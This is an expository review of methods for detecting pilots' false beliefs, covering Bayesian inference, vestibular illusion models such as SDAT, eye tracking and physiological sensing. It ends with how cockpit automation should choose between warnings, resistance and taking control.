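In a slip, the pilot makes an unintended movement. A pilot might knock the stick while reaching across the cockpit, or pull it back by accident during a large sideways input. The Air France 447 investigators looked for such a slip. In the recorded check of the controls before take-off, they found that the pilot's sideways inputs had not included a pull on the stick. They were also reasonably certain that a badly adjusted seat had not caused a slip.

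A startled pilot may pull back on the controls before forming any view about whether that is safe. The axiom still attributes a belief in safety to him, because it assumes that every action comes with such a belief. For the same reason, it treats ignorance as false belief. The Copa captain may never have thought about what the standby indicator showed, but in the logic his roll to the right counts as evidence that he had a false belief about it.

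Finally, a pilot may knowingly exceed a limit because the alternative is worse, for example by pulling harder than the manual allows to avoid hitting a mountain. Ahrenbach and Goodloe, who developed the predecessor, handled this by judging whether an action is safe for the aircraft, all things considered. The axiom then still holds, since the pilot does believe that pulling is the safest choice. But the system can no longer take the safety precondition from the flight manual alone. It also needs data about the mountain, and without that data it will wrongly infer that the pilot has a false belief.

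The derivation also assumes that the system is right that s is false, so a sensor fault can make a pilot who is right appear mistaken. The harm from such errors depends on what the system does next. Ahrenbach planned a monitor that would infer which readings the pilot had missed and dim the less important ones. Dimming a display for a pilot who merely slipped would probably do little harm, but overriding a pilot who was avoiding a mountain could be fatal.

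Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use logic differently, without guessing at the pilot's reasons. They work out what an operator can know from what the operator can see. If two situations produce the same display, the operator cannot tell them apart. For example, a driver whose brake-fluid light is off cannot tell whether the fluid level is sufficient or the level is low and the light is broken. They call an operator's knowledge adequate if it always enables the operator to recognise when the system is in an abnormal state.

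This method can reveal a poor display before anyone flies with it. But it gives only an upper limit on what the operator knows, because Moses and Shamo assume that the operator perceives the display correctly and understands it. The flying pilot of Air France 447, for example, could have known about the change to alternate law, but may not have noticed or understood it.

### Finding the smallest change of belief

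When a pilot acts against what the instruments show, and the action wasn't a slip, he must have disregarded something, perhaps a reading, an earlier belief or a rule he learned in training. Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, in *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, search for the smallest set of such omissions that would make the behaviour consistent.

The program starts from the operator's initial beliefs, rules of reasoning and goals, and from what he could observe and what he did at each step. It first adds the new observations to his existing beliefs. If these contradict each other, it removes just enough to restore consistency. It then adds his action and his goals for the next step, and repairs any new contradiction in the same way. It may not remove the action or physical facts, for example that nobody can push and pull the stick at the same time.

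Such a repair is called a minimal correction set. Removing the whole set restores consistency, and putting any member back restores the contradiction. There are usually several such sets. In the model of Air France 447, the pilot at first observes buffet, the stall alarm and a displayed acceleration. By his rules, buffet and the alarm each mean a stall, and acceleration means overspeed. The model does not allow a stall and overspeed at once, so at least one of these observations or rules has to be removed.

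One option is to drop the acceleration reading or its rule, which leaves him believing the aircraft is stalled. The other is to drop either the buffet or its rule, and also either the alarm or its rule. This removes both grounds for inferring a stall and leaves him believing the aircraft is in overspeed. If only these readings and rules can be dropped, two minimal corrections lead to the stall belief and four to the overspeed belief.

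Overspeed has more corrections only because there were two signs of a stall to disregard, so the higher count does not make overspeed twice as likely. A third sign would raise the number from four to eight, because each additional piece of evidence against a belief adds more ways to ignore the evidence.

Fouillard and colleagues modelled the accident in four steps, in which the pilot pulls, pulls again, pushes and finally pulls. The choices at each step multiply, and the program found 903 scenarios. In one of them, the sequence is as follows:

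1. The pilot disregards the stall alarm and no longer connects buffet with a stall. He believes that the aircraft is flying too fast, and pulls.
2. The alarm stops, but the aircraft is losing height, which he takes as another sign of overspeed. He gives up the rule that pulling cures overspeed, yet pulls again.
3. He disregards the flight director, which is still guiding him to pull, and pushes.
4. The alarm returns. He no longer accepts that it means a stall, and pulls.

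To choose among the scenarios, the researchers looked for patterns that match known cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. The first step fits attention bias, which is focusing on one worrying sign and missing another. The second fits commitment bias, which is persisting with an action that has failed, and the fourth fits confirmation bias, which is favoring information that supports an existing belief. This scenario covers the three factors the researchers had taken from the official investigation and adds commitment bias, which the investigators had not mentioned.

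Other scenarios depart from the official analysis. In one, the pilot never connects the alarm with a stall, perhaps because he had so little training with it, and by the fourth step he has no idea what to do. Some scenarios are absurd, such as one in which the pilot discards every rule for recognising a stall or overspeed, so his first pull is a random choice.

The method improves on Ahrenbach's logic by producing a list of rival explanations instead of a single conclusion. It can also represent a pilot who has forgotten a rule, which is closer to ignorance than to a false belief. But it still treats every action as one that made sense to the pilot. The model of the accident also leaves out the thrust levers, so it can't consider the pilot's use of full thrust, which is evidence against the pilot believing the aircraft was in overspeed.

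The researchers compared the scenarios with the bias patterns by hand and had not yet asked aviation experts to assess them. An onboard system would have to make this comparison in seconds. It would also need an estimate of how likely each explanation is, which the bias patterns do not provide.

### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule can supply those probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has just taken off at night. The instruments show a normal climb, and the pilot pushes the stick hard forward. The pilot may falsely believe that the nose is too high, an illusion that the acceleration of take-off can cause. Or the pilot may know the aircraft's attitude and be pushing deliberately after seeing another aircraft ahead. The push may also be a slip.

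With three explanations, probabilities are easier to use than odds. The system multiplies each explanation's prior, its probability before the push, by the likelihood of such a push if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all three to get the posterior, the explanation's probability after the push. All the numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a hard push | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
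|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| Correct belief, deliberate action | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

A false belief was unlikely beforehand, but it is now the leading explanation because pilots who know the climb is normal rarely push hard. The chance that the pilot has no false belief is still almost one in three. A system based on Ahrenbach's axiom would have treated the false belief as certain.

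If the likelihood of a deliberate push were 5% instead of 1%, as it might be in busy airspace, the probability of a false belief would drop to about 38%. A deliberate push would then be the most likely explanation, at 56%.

A second observation can strengthen or overturn the conclusion. The probability that the pilot keeps pushing for two more seconds might be 0.8 with a false belief, 0.5 with a deliberate push and 0.05 with a slip, since people usually correct a slip quickly. The probabilities of letting go sooner are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. Alternatively, the pilot might call out "traffic ahead", with a probability of 0.5 if the push was deliberate and 0.01 otherwise.

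| What the system observes after the push | False belief | Deliberate | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further yet | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| The pilot keeps pushing | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| The pilot lets go | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| The pilot calls out traffic | 6% | 93% | 1% |

Waiting for better evidence takes time, and two seconds is a long time close to the ground.

All three explanations assume that the instruments are right. A fourth is that the nose really is too high and the attitude data are wrong. If this explanation has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and a hard push is as likely under it as under a false belief, its posterior probability is about 1%. With a prior of one in a hundred, the posterior is about 12%. The system would get that prior from its sensor checks.

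To correct the pilot, a system must also identify the specific false belief. A pilot who pushes the controls forward may think that the nose is too high, that the aircraft is about to stall, or that the autopilot is about to climb. A search like Fouillard and colleagues' could generate these candidates, and Bayes' rule could then rank them by probability.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

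Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, including beliefs one knows to be false. Cognitive scientists have modelled how people do this as a form of Bayesian inference. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model in 2011 that infers beliefs and desires together, and a 2017 version by Baker and colleagues also covers what the other person can see. In a simplified form in which the belief stays fixed, the inference is

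P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action 1 | goal, belief) × P(action 2 | goal, belief) × …

The system has to infer the pilot's goal and belief together because an action rarely reveals either on its own. A pilot who pulls on the stick may want to climb and know that the aircraft is level, or may want to stay level and think that it is descending. If the system knows that air traffic control has just cleared the aircraft to climb, the first explanation becomes more likely.

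Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied similar reasoning to people's beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. They assumed that a person who performs badly may be doing nearly the right thing for a machine that works differently from the real one, whereas earlier methods for inferring goals usually treated poor performance as random error or a known bias. This can happen in mode confusion, where a pilot who pulls hard in alternate law may be flying well for an aircraft in normal law.

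In their model, the probability that a person chooses an action rises with how good the person expects the outcome to be:

P(action) = exp(Q of that action) / sum of exp(Q) over all available actions

Q is the expected value of an action, including its later consequences, given how the person believes the machine works. If Q is 2 higher for pushing than for pulling, the person is about 7.4 times as likely to push as to pull. The algorithm takes observations of people performing tasks with known goals and searches for the version of the machine's physics that would make their actions most probable.

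Several possible beliefs may explain a person's actions equally well. If the person performs only one task, their actions are consistent with a belief that every control leads straight to the target. The researchers therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments they also made the algorithm favour beliefs close to the real physics. In one simulation, they programmed an artificial user to act as if objects had no inertia, and the algorithm correctly inferred this false belief.

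They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. The algorithm inferred that the participants played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. In the assisted rounds, the computer worked out where the player expected each command to take the spacecraft, then chose the command that would bring it closest to there in the real game.

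Players landed successfully much more often with this help and crashed much less often, and both differences were highly statistically significant. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The spacecraft also moved 30% more slowly on average, and players' actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

The improvement is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it, since nobody could measure their beliefs directly. Someone who understands the physics but cannot react in time would also find a slower spacecraft easier to land. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know how a system works and still plan with a simpler model, because the full one takes too much thought.

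The method would be harder to apply in a cockpit. It assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout, and the algorithm used five attempts by every player at each of nine landing sites. A pilot's false belief may form within seconds, in a situation the pilot has never met. The algorithm is also designed to find false beliefs about how the controls work, whereas a pilot may be wrong about the aircraft's current state, as in a graveyard spiral.

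Related research has continued, mostly with simple tasks. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) addressed a similar problem using foraging behaviour. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models how observers assess statements about what an agent believes. Its algorithm lists every combination of goal and starting situation, and multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of each observed action. To keep the calculation manageable, however, the model assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, so the agent can never have a false belief about them.

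In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen studied how such inferences change as evidence accumulates. They showed ten people a series of pictures of a robot going to one of two charging stations, and asked after each picture which station it preferred. The robot also wanted to save energy, so choosing the nearer station revealed little about its preference. In five of the eight tasks, the early pictures suggested one preference and the later ones the opposite. A Bayesian model that had not been tuned to the participants' answers matched their ratings closely (R² = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), though its estimates were generally more cautious than theirs.

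The experiment concerned preferences, but the same problem arises with beliefs. If a pilot's command has an obvious reason, such as a clearance to climb, it reveals little about what the pilot thinks the aircraft is doing. A cockpit system might also have to act on its early conclusions, which neither the people nor the model in the experiment had to do.

### Cockpit assistants

Engineers have built cockpit assistants that infer what a crew is trying to do. An early example was CASSY, a German system flown in a test aircraft in 1994. It predicted the crew's actions from the flight plan and normal procedures, then compared them with what the crew did. If they differed, it tried to determine whether the crew had made an error or changed its plan. CAMA, a later assistant for military aircraft, used fuzzy rules for the same purpose, which allow an action to partly match a description.

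The European project A-PiMod aimed to build a virtual crew member. *Multi-dimensional Pilot Crew State Inference for Improved Pilot Crew-Automation Partnership* (Suck and Fortmann, 2015) describes the plan for the project's pilot model, which would infer the crew's situation awareness, workload and intentions from their speech, gaze and actions.

The project's researchers later tested the part that recognises intentions. Six professional crews flew descents and approaches in a simulator with the autopilot on, and an expert marked which task each crew was performing at each moment. The researchers then trained a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of hidden states from visible signs. The hidden states were eight flight tasks, such as changing altitude or setting the flaps, and the visible signs were the buttons, knobs and levers the pilots used. The model learned how often each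 task followed another and how often each control was used during each task.

On two recorded flights not used for training, the model's most probable task was wrong only 0.69% of the time. Excluding periods when the pilots were only monitoring, the error rate was 0.39%. The researchers attributed this accuracy partly to how closely each task was tied to particular controls. A pilot who moves the flap lever is almost certainly setting the flaps. The model did not infer why the pilot was performing a task, and a pilot who selects a lower altitude because of a misread clearance uses the same knob as one who has read it correctly.

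## Predicting a false belief from what the pilot feels and sees

A system that infers a pilot's beliefs from commands cannot do so until the pilot gives a command, and in a graveyard spiral the first revealing command may be the pull that tightens the turn. A system can also predict false beliefs from their causes, by calculating what the aircraft's motion has made the pilot feel and recording what the pilot has looked at. If the pilot probably feels level in a 30-degree bank and has not looked at the attitude indicator since before the turn, the pilot is likely to hold a false belief, even before doing anything wrong.

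### How the inner ear's signals fade and mislead

Each semicircular canal contains fluid. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hair cells, which signal the rotation to the brain. In a steady turn the fluid catches up, the hairs straighten and the sensation fades. A simple model treats this as exponential decay:

felt rotation = actual rotation × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the turn became steady and τ, the time constant, is the time the sensation takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

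Suppose an aircraft turns at a steady 3 degrees per second, a common rate in instrument flight, and τ is 15 seconds. After 20 seconds, the pilot feels a turn of only 3 × e^(−20/15), or about 0.8 degrees per second. If the pilot then stops the turn quickly, the canals register a change of 3 degrees per second in the opposite direction. The pilot now feels a turn of about 2.2 degrees per second the other way (0.8 − 3 = −2.2) while flying straight.

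These numbers depend heavily on τ, and researchers use different values for it. *Multisensory Integration for Pilot Spatial Orientation* (Small, Keller and colleagues, 2006) used a decay rate of 0.12 per second, or a τ of about 8 seconds. With that value, the pilot would feel only 0.3 degrees per second of rotation after 20 seconds, and 2.7 degrees per second in the opposite direction when the rotation stops.

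The canals also miss gentle changes. Under Mulder's law, a person notices a rotation only if the angular acceleration multiplied by its duration exceeds a threshold. Small and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 degrees per second but list other estimates from 1.1 to 3.2, depending on the researcher and the axis of rotation. If an aircraft eases into a roll of 1 degree per second, the product is only 1 degree per second, so the pilot doesn't feel the roll, even though the aircraft is banked at 20 degrees twenty seconds later.

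Another formula gives the size of the false pitch-up during forward acceleration. If the pilot interprets the combined force of gravity and acceleration as gravity alone, then

felt pitch = actual pitch + arctan(forward acceleration / vertical load)

with both quantities in g. In level flight the vertical load is 1 g, so a forward acceleration of 0.2 g adds arctan(0.2), or about 11 degrees. A pilot who responds by pushing the nose down makes the illusion worse. If the push reduces the vertical load to 0.8 g, the false pitch grows to 14 degrees, and the dive may also add to the forward acceleration.

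The full 11 degrees takes time to develop. According to *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, people first feel that they are moving forward, and the sensation shifts towards tilt as the acceleration continues. The brain normally uses the semicircular canals to help distinguish the two, since a real tilt involves rotation. When the canals' response has died away and no horizon is visible, the brain has little information left to rule out a tilt.

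### Modelling the sensation in real time

Alion Science and Technology, an American engineering company, turned these calculations into software with Air Force funding. Its Spatial Disorientation Analysis Tool (SDAT) examines flight recordings after an accident. SDAT's detection code runs faster than real time, and a companion system meant for the cockpit, the Spatial Orientation Aiding System (SOAS), uses the same code to decide when to help the pilot.

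At each moment, the software reads the aircraft's attitude, heading, speed and load. It applies the threshold and the decay formula to roll and heading, and the arctangent formula to pitch. It then compares the motion the pilot should feel with the actual motion.

The 2006 software does not model vision, because Small and colleagues knew of no way to quantify how strongly vision overrides the inner ear. It predicts what a pilot would feel without visual cues, or while ignoring them. It makes the same prediction for a pilot looking at a clear horizon as for one in cloud, and Small and colleagues expected most false detections to happen in good visibility.

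Observer, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes its name from a method in control engineering for estimating something that sensors cannot measure directly. It assumes that the brain works in a similar way:

1. The brain holds an estimate of the head's rotation, its acceleration and the direction of gravity.
2. It predicts the signals that the canals and otoliths should produce if this estimate is right.
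3. It compares the prediction with the actual signals.
4. It uses the differences to correct the estimate, giving some more weight than others.

The researchers set the weights so that the model's output matches laboratory data on people and animals. This design lets canal and otolith signals influence each other, whereas the original SDAT calculated pitch from the otoliths alone. Observer can also use visual cues, although *Modeling and Mitigating Spatial Disorientation in Low G Environments* (Small, Oman and colleagues, 2011) describes that part as preliminary.

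Lawson, Williams and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding of a Key Aspect of Situation Awareness* that a later model of the same type reproduces more than a dozen sensations and illusions known from laboratory work. Its time constant of 5.7 seconds for the canals is not directly comparable with the 8 seconds in SDAT, because the later model adds a model of how the brain processes the canals' signals. The specialists whom Lawson and colleagues consulted ranked the weighting of the different senses as the most important open question. A cockpit system would need an answer to it, since a pilot's eyes and inner ear often give conflicting signals.

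Alion and MIT spent four years trying to combine their models, SDAT and Observer, for NASA. Observer predicts sensations but, unlike SDAT, does not identify illusions. The teams concluded that they could not fully merge the models, which had different philosophies and needed different data. They settled for a version of SDAT that lets the user choose Observer to calculate the sensations.

### Recognising an illusion in stages

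A difference between felt and actual motion is common in flight and usually harmless. SDAT therefore looks for a sequence of events typical of each illusion, and its certainty rises with each event. Small and colleagues (2006) give these sequences for the leans and the graveyard spiral:

| Stage | The leans | The graveyard spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft begins to roll too slowly for the pilot to feel | The pilot feels a turn at least 5 degrees per second slower than the real one |
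| 2 | The bank changes by at least 5 degrees and stays there for at least 5 seconds | The turn slows or stops, and the pilot feels a turn the other way |
| 3 | The aircraft loses height | The aircraft turns back the original way, and the pilot feels little of it |
| 4 | The aircraft rolls quickly, probably back towards level | The aircraft is steeply banked and descending |
| 5 | The pilot's head tilts away from the felt bank | The pilot pulls the nose up |

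In the leans, the software's confidence is lowest when a false belief is most likely. During stages 2 and 3, the pilot may well believe the wings are level when they are not, but the software's confidence is still low. It becomes high at stage 4, because the pilot has probably read the attitude indicator and corrected the bank. By then the pilot may feel the illusion but rightly disregard it.

In the sequence for the graveyard spiral, the software reaches high certainty only after the pilot has made a wrong command, because the later stages include the pilot's own mistaken responses. The first stage can also miss ordinary turns. In the earlier example, the difference between felt and actual rotation could never exceed 3 degrees per second, so it would not reach the threshold of 5. Users can lower that threshold, but the software would then react to more harmless turns.

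SDAT also has a sequence for the Coriolis illusion, a violent tumbling sensation that can follow a head movement during a long turn. The sequence requires data on the pilot's head position, which flight recordings rarely contain.

### Tests in a simulator and on accident records

The model's main laboratory test used a rotating simulator at the US Air Force Academy. The simulator spun pilots and non-pilots at 20, 70 or 120 degrees per second for 10, 20 or 40 seconds, and they rated the strength of the illusions they felt. *On Line and Off-Line Tools for Preventing and Analyzing Vestibular Spatial Disorientation* (Wickens, Small and colleagues, 2007) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the model's predictions and the ratings across the nine combinations of speed and duration.

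The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the decay rate of 0.12 to fit the results of the same experiment, so the model was not predicting entirely new data. The correlation also shows only that predictions and ratings rise and fall together, and it would be the same if every predicted illusion were twice as strong. Even the slowest spin in the experiment was nearly seven times as fast as a turn of 3 degrees per second.

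The model may fit well across conditions and still not predict what a particular pilot feels. In an informal flight test, a safety pilot flew two blindfolded volunteers through a series of manoeuvres. When he held a left bank of 30 degrees for a minute, one volunteer felt a bank of at most 1.4 degrees, and the other felt 23.5. The flight data recorder malfunctioned, so the researchers could not properly compare these reports with the model.

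The researchers also ran SDAT on 12 recordings of accidents and incidents involving suspected disorientation. In their 2006 count, its results agreed with the official findings in six cases and disagreed in two. Three cases were inconclusive, and one recording was corrupted. Wickens and colleagues later reported useful results in 7 of 9 analyses (78%), meaning that SDAT found an inner-ear illusion where the investigators had, or found none where they had ruled one out.

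The later count leaves out some of the recordings. Wickens and colleagues explain that two Air Force cases clearly did not involve the inner ear, so SDAT was the wrong tool for them. Leaving them out is reasonable when studying an accident afterwards, but a system in flight would have to work without being told which kind of illusion to expect.

The individual cases show both kinds of error. In October 2000, a light aircraft carrying Governor Mel Carnahan of Missouri crashed at night in bad weather after its main attitude indicator failed. SDAT found three episodes of the leans. Two of them coincided with turns that air traffic control had ordered, so the pilot probably made those turns deliberately. If SDAT had been running during the flight, those two detections could have been false alarms.

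Another recording came from a military aircraft flying in formation at night. The pilot rolled upside down several times and told his leader he was disoriented, but SDAT found no illusion. Most of the rolls were fast enough for him to feel. Other specialists thought he may have misread the attitude symbols on his head-up display, which projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot. An inner-ear model cannot detect that kind of error.

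The researchers also changed the model in response to the accidents. In January 2001, a King Air 200 lost electrical power at night near Strasburg, Colorado, and spiralled into the ground. Federal investigators concluded that a graveyard spiral had contributed. SDAT detected the leans and a turn that the pilot could no longer feel, but its graveyard spiral sequence did not fit because the aircraft had made one long turn. The researchers then broadened their definitions of both illusions. The change was sensible, but these accidents can no longer independently test the new definitions.

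For each recording, the researchers reran the software with different settings and accepted a detected illusion only if it appeared across a range of them. They did not test SDAT on a set of normal flights, so they could not estimate how often it would raise a false alarm. Even a low false alarm rate could make most alarms wrong. Suppose a pilot becomes disoriented on one flight in 100, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other flights. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

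### What the pilot has looked at

A pilot's false sense of motion is less likely to become a false belief if the pilot is reading the attitude indicator. Eye tracking can help a system judge whether the pilot is reading it. Eye tracking also applies to mode confusion, which does not involve the inner ear.

*Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload* compared pilots' gaze in flights with and without disorienting events. Pilots spent a larger share of their time looking at the attitude indicator in flights with these events. But they reported noticing every type of event except featureless terrain, so the extra looking may have come mostly from pilots who knew something was wrong and were checking. A system that treated it as a sign of false belief could therefore flag pilots who had already recognized the problem.

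The results for single events were mixed. The leans impaired the pilots' mental arithmetic but had no significant effect on their gaze. Featureless terrain, the event they did not notice, changed where they looked. Their gaze may have shifted because they were disoriented without recognising it, or just because there was less to see outside.

A system could record which facts the pilot has had a chance to notice, instead of looking for a typical pattern of gaze. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built such a record for a household robot. The robot keeps one map of its estimates of where objects are and another of its estimates of where a person believes they are. When an object moves, the robot updates the second map only if the person could have seen the new location. Until then, the second map keeps the old location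 and may represent a false belief.

In the simulation, the robot follows a person through their house after most objects have been moved in the person's absence. The robot cannot always see the person, so it estimates their route between sightings and which objects they could see along the way. Its estimates of where the person believed each object to be were off by about 0.36 metres on average. Errors of up to 0.25 metres occurred even when nothing had moved, largely because of limitations in the simulator.

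A cockpit version could list each display and mode, when it last changed, and whether the pilot has looked at it since. On Air France 447, a system with an eye tracker could have checked whether the flying pilot had looked at the line of text showing the flight director's new mode. If he had not, it could have inferred that he probably still believed the old mode was active.

However, Kolb and colleagues assume that a person notices everything in view. Their experiment could not test this assumption because its simulated person had perfect perception. Real pilots can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no record with a probability that depends, for example, on how long an object was visible, though even a long look would not prove that the pilot had understood the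 display.

A gaze record can also miss things a pilot knows. The monitoring pilot on Air France 447 read out the change to alternate law, so his colleague could have learned of it without looking at any display. A useful record would have to include speech, but this raises the same problem, because people can hear words without taking them in.

Air-Guardian, which MIT researchers presented in 2022, uses gaze to decide whether the pilot or an automated controller should fly. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, and a saliency map highlights the visual features that most influence the controller, a neural network. The pilot flies when the two patterns match, but the controller intervenes if they differ too much. The researchers tested the system with a simulated aeroplane and a small four-rotor drone.

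Air-Guardian compares the pilot's attention with the controller's, but attention is only indirect evidence of belief. Both could focus on the runway while the pilot misjudges its distance. They could also focus on different things because the pilot has spotted a danger that the controller has not detected.

### Signals from the heart and brain

Researchers have tried to assess the pilot's state more directly with physiological sensors that record heart rate, breathing, sweating and, through electrodes on the scalp, electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG).

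The heart responds quickly to signals from the inner ear. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, a review from August 2026, describes an experiment in which a sudden backward drop of the head raised people's heart rate within about half a second. Patients with inner-ear damage did not respond this way. But otolith signals reach the nerves that control the heart whether or not the brain interprets them as tilt. A pilot who falsely believes the nose is rising and one who feels it rising but trusts the attitude indicator could therefore show the same change in heart rate.

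Brain measurements have a similar problem. In *Windows into the mind*, Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to measure mental workload by combining EEG with a method that uses light to track oxygen in the brain's blood supply. In an experiment with 35 people, the combination distinguished four levels of task difficulty. But in a second experiment, the EEG signals from the front of the head that had risen with workload also rose with fatigue, so a rise in those signals could not show which was the cause.

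Hamann and Carstengerdes also cite earlier studies that used both methods to classify workload, with accuracies from 49% to more than 80%, mostly in controlled laboratory tasks. Even a perfectly accurate measure of workload would not show what a pilot believes, because a pilot who wrongly feels level may be relaxed, while one who has noticed the conflict may be working hard to resolve it.

Some recent studies have looked for signs of disorientation itself. In *From unrecognized to incapacitating*, Yuan, Ng and colleagues recorded EEG and eye movements from 16 cadet pilots during visual illusions in a simulator. They wanted to distinguish unrecognised, recognised and incapacitating disorientation, which earlier detection methods had not done. The 2026 review also cites a simulator study of five instrument-rated pilots whose brain, heart and breathing signals changed during disorientation.

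The review concludes that nobody has yet shown a reproducible signature that separates an unrecognised illusion from motion sickness, workload, stress or the physical effects of the manoeuvre. It calls for tests on pilots and manoeuvres new to the detector, with counts of missed events and false alarms per flight hour. There are still no such error rates for detecting unrecognised disorientation in real flight. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* casts doubt on whether unrecognised disorientation has any measurable sign, which is one reason to calculate the disorientation from the aircraft's motion instead.

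### Combining motion, gaze and commands

Motion models and gaze records can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The model estimates how misleading the pilot's sensations are, and the gaze record indicates whether the pilot has had a chance to correct them. Jordan Dixon, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, set out to build a detector that uses both, according to Draper, an American non-profit engineering company. Dixon planned to calibrate it to individual pilots, which could help account for differences like those between the two blindfolded volunteers.

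The result can serve as the prior probability when the system interprets a command. In the earlier example of a hard push after a night take-off, the prior for a false belief was 5%, and the push raised it to 68%. Suppose instead that the prior is already 30% because the aircraft has accelerated strongly and the pilot has not looked at the attitude indicator. The same push then raises the probability to 95%, if the relative probabilities of the other explanations stay the same.

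If the pilot has just looked at the attitude indicator, the prior should be lower. How much lower depends on how often pilots look without taking in what they see. Suppose this happens in one look out of ten, and the other nine correct the belief.

| What the system knows before the push | Probability of a false belief before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a night take-off | 5% | 68% |
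| Strong acceleration, no look at the attitude indicator | 30% | 95% |
| Strong acceleration, one recent look | 3% | 56% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a system should not treat a look as proof of knowledge. Doing so would set the prior in the last row to zero, and under Bayes' rule no later command, however wrong, could raise the probability of a false belief above zero.

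## Choosing between a warning, resistance and taking control

The right response depends on how likely the pilot is to be wrong, how much harm could result from intervening or not intervening, and how much time is left. A warning leaves the decision to the pilot, who may ignore it. Soft protection resists the pilot's command, but the pilot can overcome it with extra force. Hard protection blocks the command, and in a takeover the system flies the aircraft itself. Stronger responses prevent more accidents when the pilot is wrong but do more harm when the pilot is right.

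### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe how much a computer does on its own with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Five levels matter most in an emergency:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
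| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and two colleagues later added Level 6.5. Inagaki (2005) explains in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that it is for emergencies in which an automatic action is indispensable but might surprise the person.

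The principle of human-centred automation requires that the person always keep final authority, which rules out automation at level 6 and above. Most collision warnings in aircraft comply. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, places the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) at level 4. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and selects a manoeuvre such as a climb, but the pilot must fly it and may disregard the advice. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany after one crew descended against its advice to climb.

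A system can also change level during an emergency. One ground-collision system for combat aircraft starts with a warning at level 4 and moves to level 6 if the pilot does not respond.

The scale does not distinguish soft from hard protection. Below level 10, it specifies who starts an action and when the person learns of it, but not whether the person can overpower the action once it has begun.

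### Omitted actions and wrong actions

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compare these responses mathematically in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They distinguish cases where a person has not taken a needed action from cases where the person is taking a wrong one. Their examples come from driving. In one, a distracted driver fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind.

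A false belief can lead a pilot to omit a necessary control input or to make a harmful one. A pilot who does not realise that the aircraft is stalling may fail to push the nose down to end the stall. A pilot who falsely feels the nose rising after a night take-off may push it down when the aircraft should be climbing. One misunderstanding can also lead to both errors, as on Air France 447, where the flying pilot kept pulling and did not lower the nose for long enough to recover. In such a case, a system that only blocked the pull would not make the nose-down input needed for recovery.

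In 1995, a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust but failed to retract the speedbrakes, which the crew had extended earlier to descend faster. This omission contributed to the crash. Inagaki argues that retracting the speedbrakes automatically could have prevented the accident. An automated system would need to infer very little about the pilot's beliefs to do this, because a pilot has almost no conceivable reason to use maximum thrust and speedbrakes together, and the more recent command shows what the pilot wants.

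When a pilot fails to take a needed action, the system first detects a danger and then checks whether the pilot has responded. When a pilot takes a wrong action, it first detects the command and then checks whether the command is dangerous.

A car can detect a failure to brake more easily than an intended lane change, because a sensor can show directly whether the driver is braking. To stop a lane change early, the system has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror. An aircraft's computers can read a stick movement directly, but only after the pilot has made it.

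### The probability of preventing an accident

For an omitted action, a warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

P(prevented by a warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(omission detected) × P(pilot acts on the warning)

If the system performs the missing action itself, the last factor no longer applies, so automatic action prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does.

For a wrong action, let d be the probability that the system detects the command and r the probability that it recognises the danger. Let h be the probability that the pilot heeds a warning and abandons the command, and s the probability that the pilot does so on feeling resistance. The probabilities of preventing an accident are then

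- d × r × h with a warning
- d × r × s with soft protection
- d × r with hard protection

A wrong intervention happens when the pilot's command is safe but the system classifies it as dangerous. If f is the probability of that mistake, then

P(wrong intervention | safe command) = d × f

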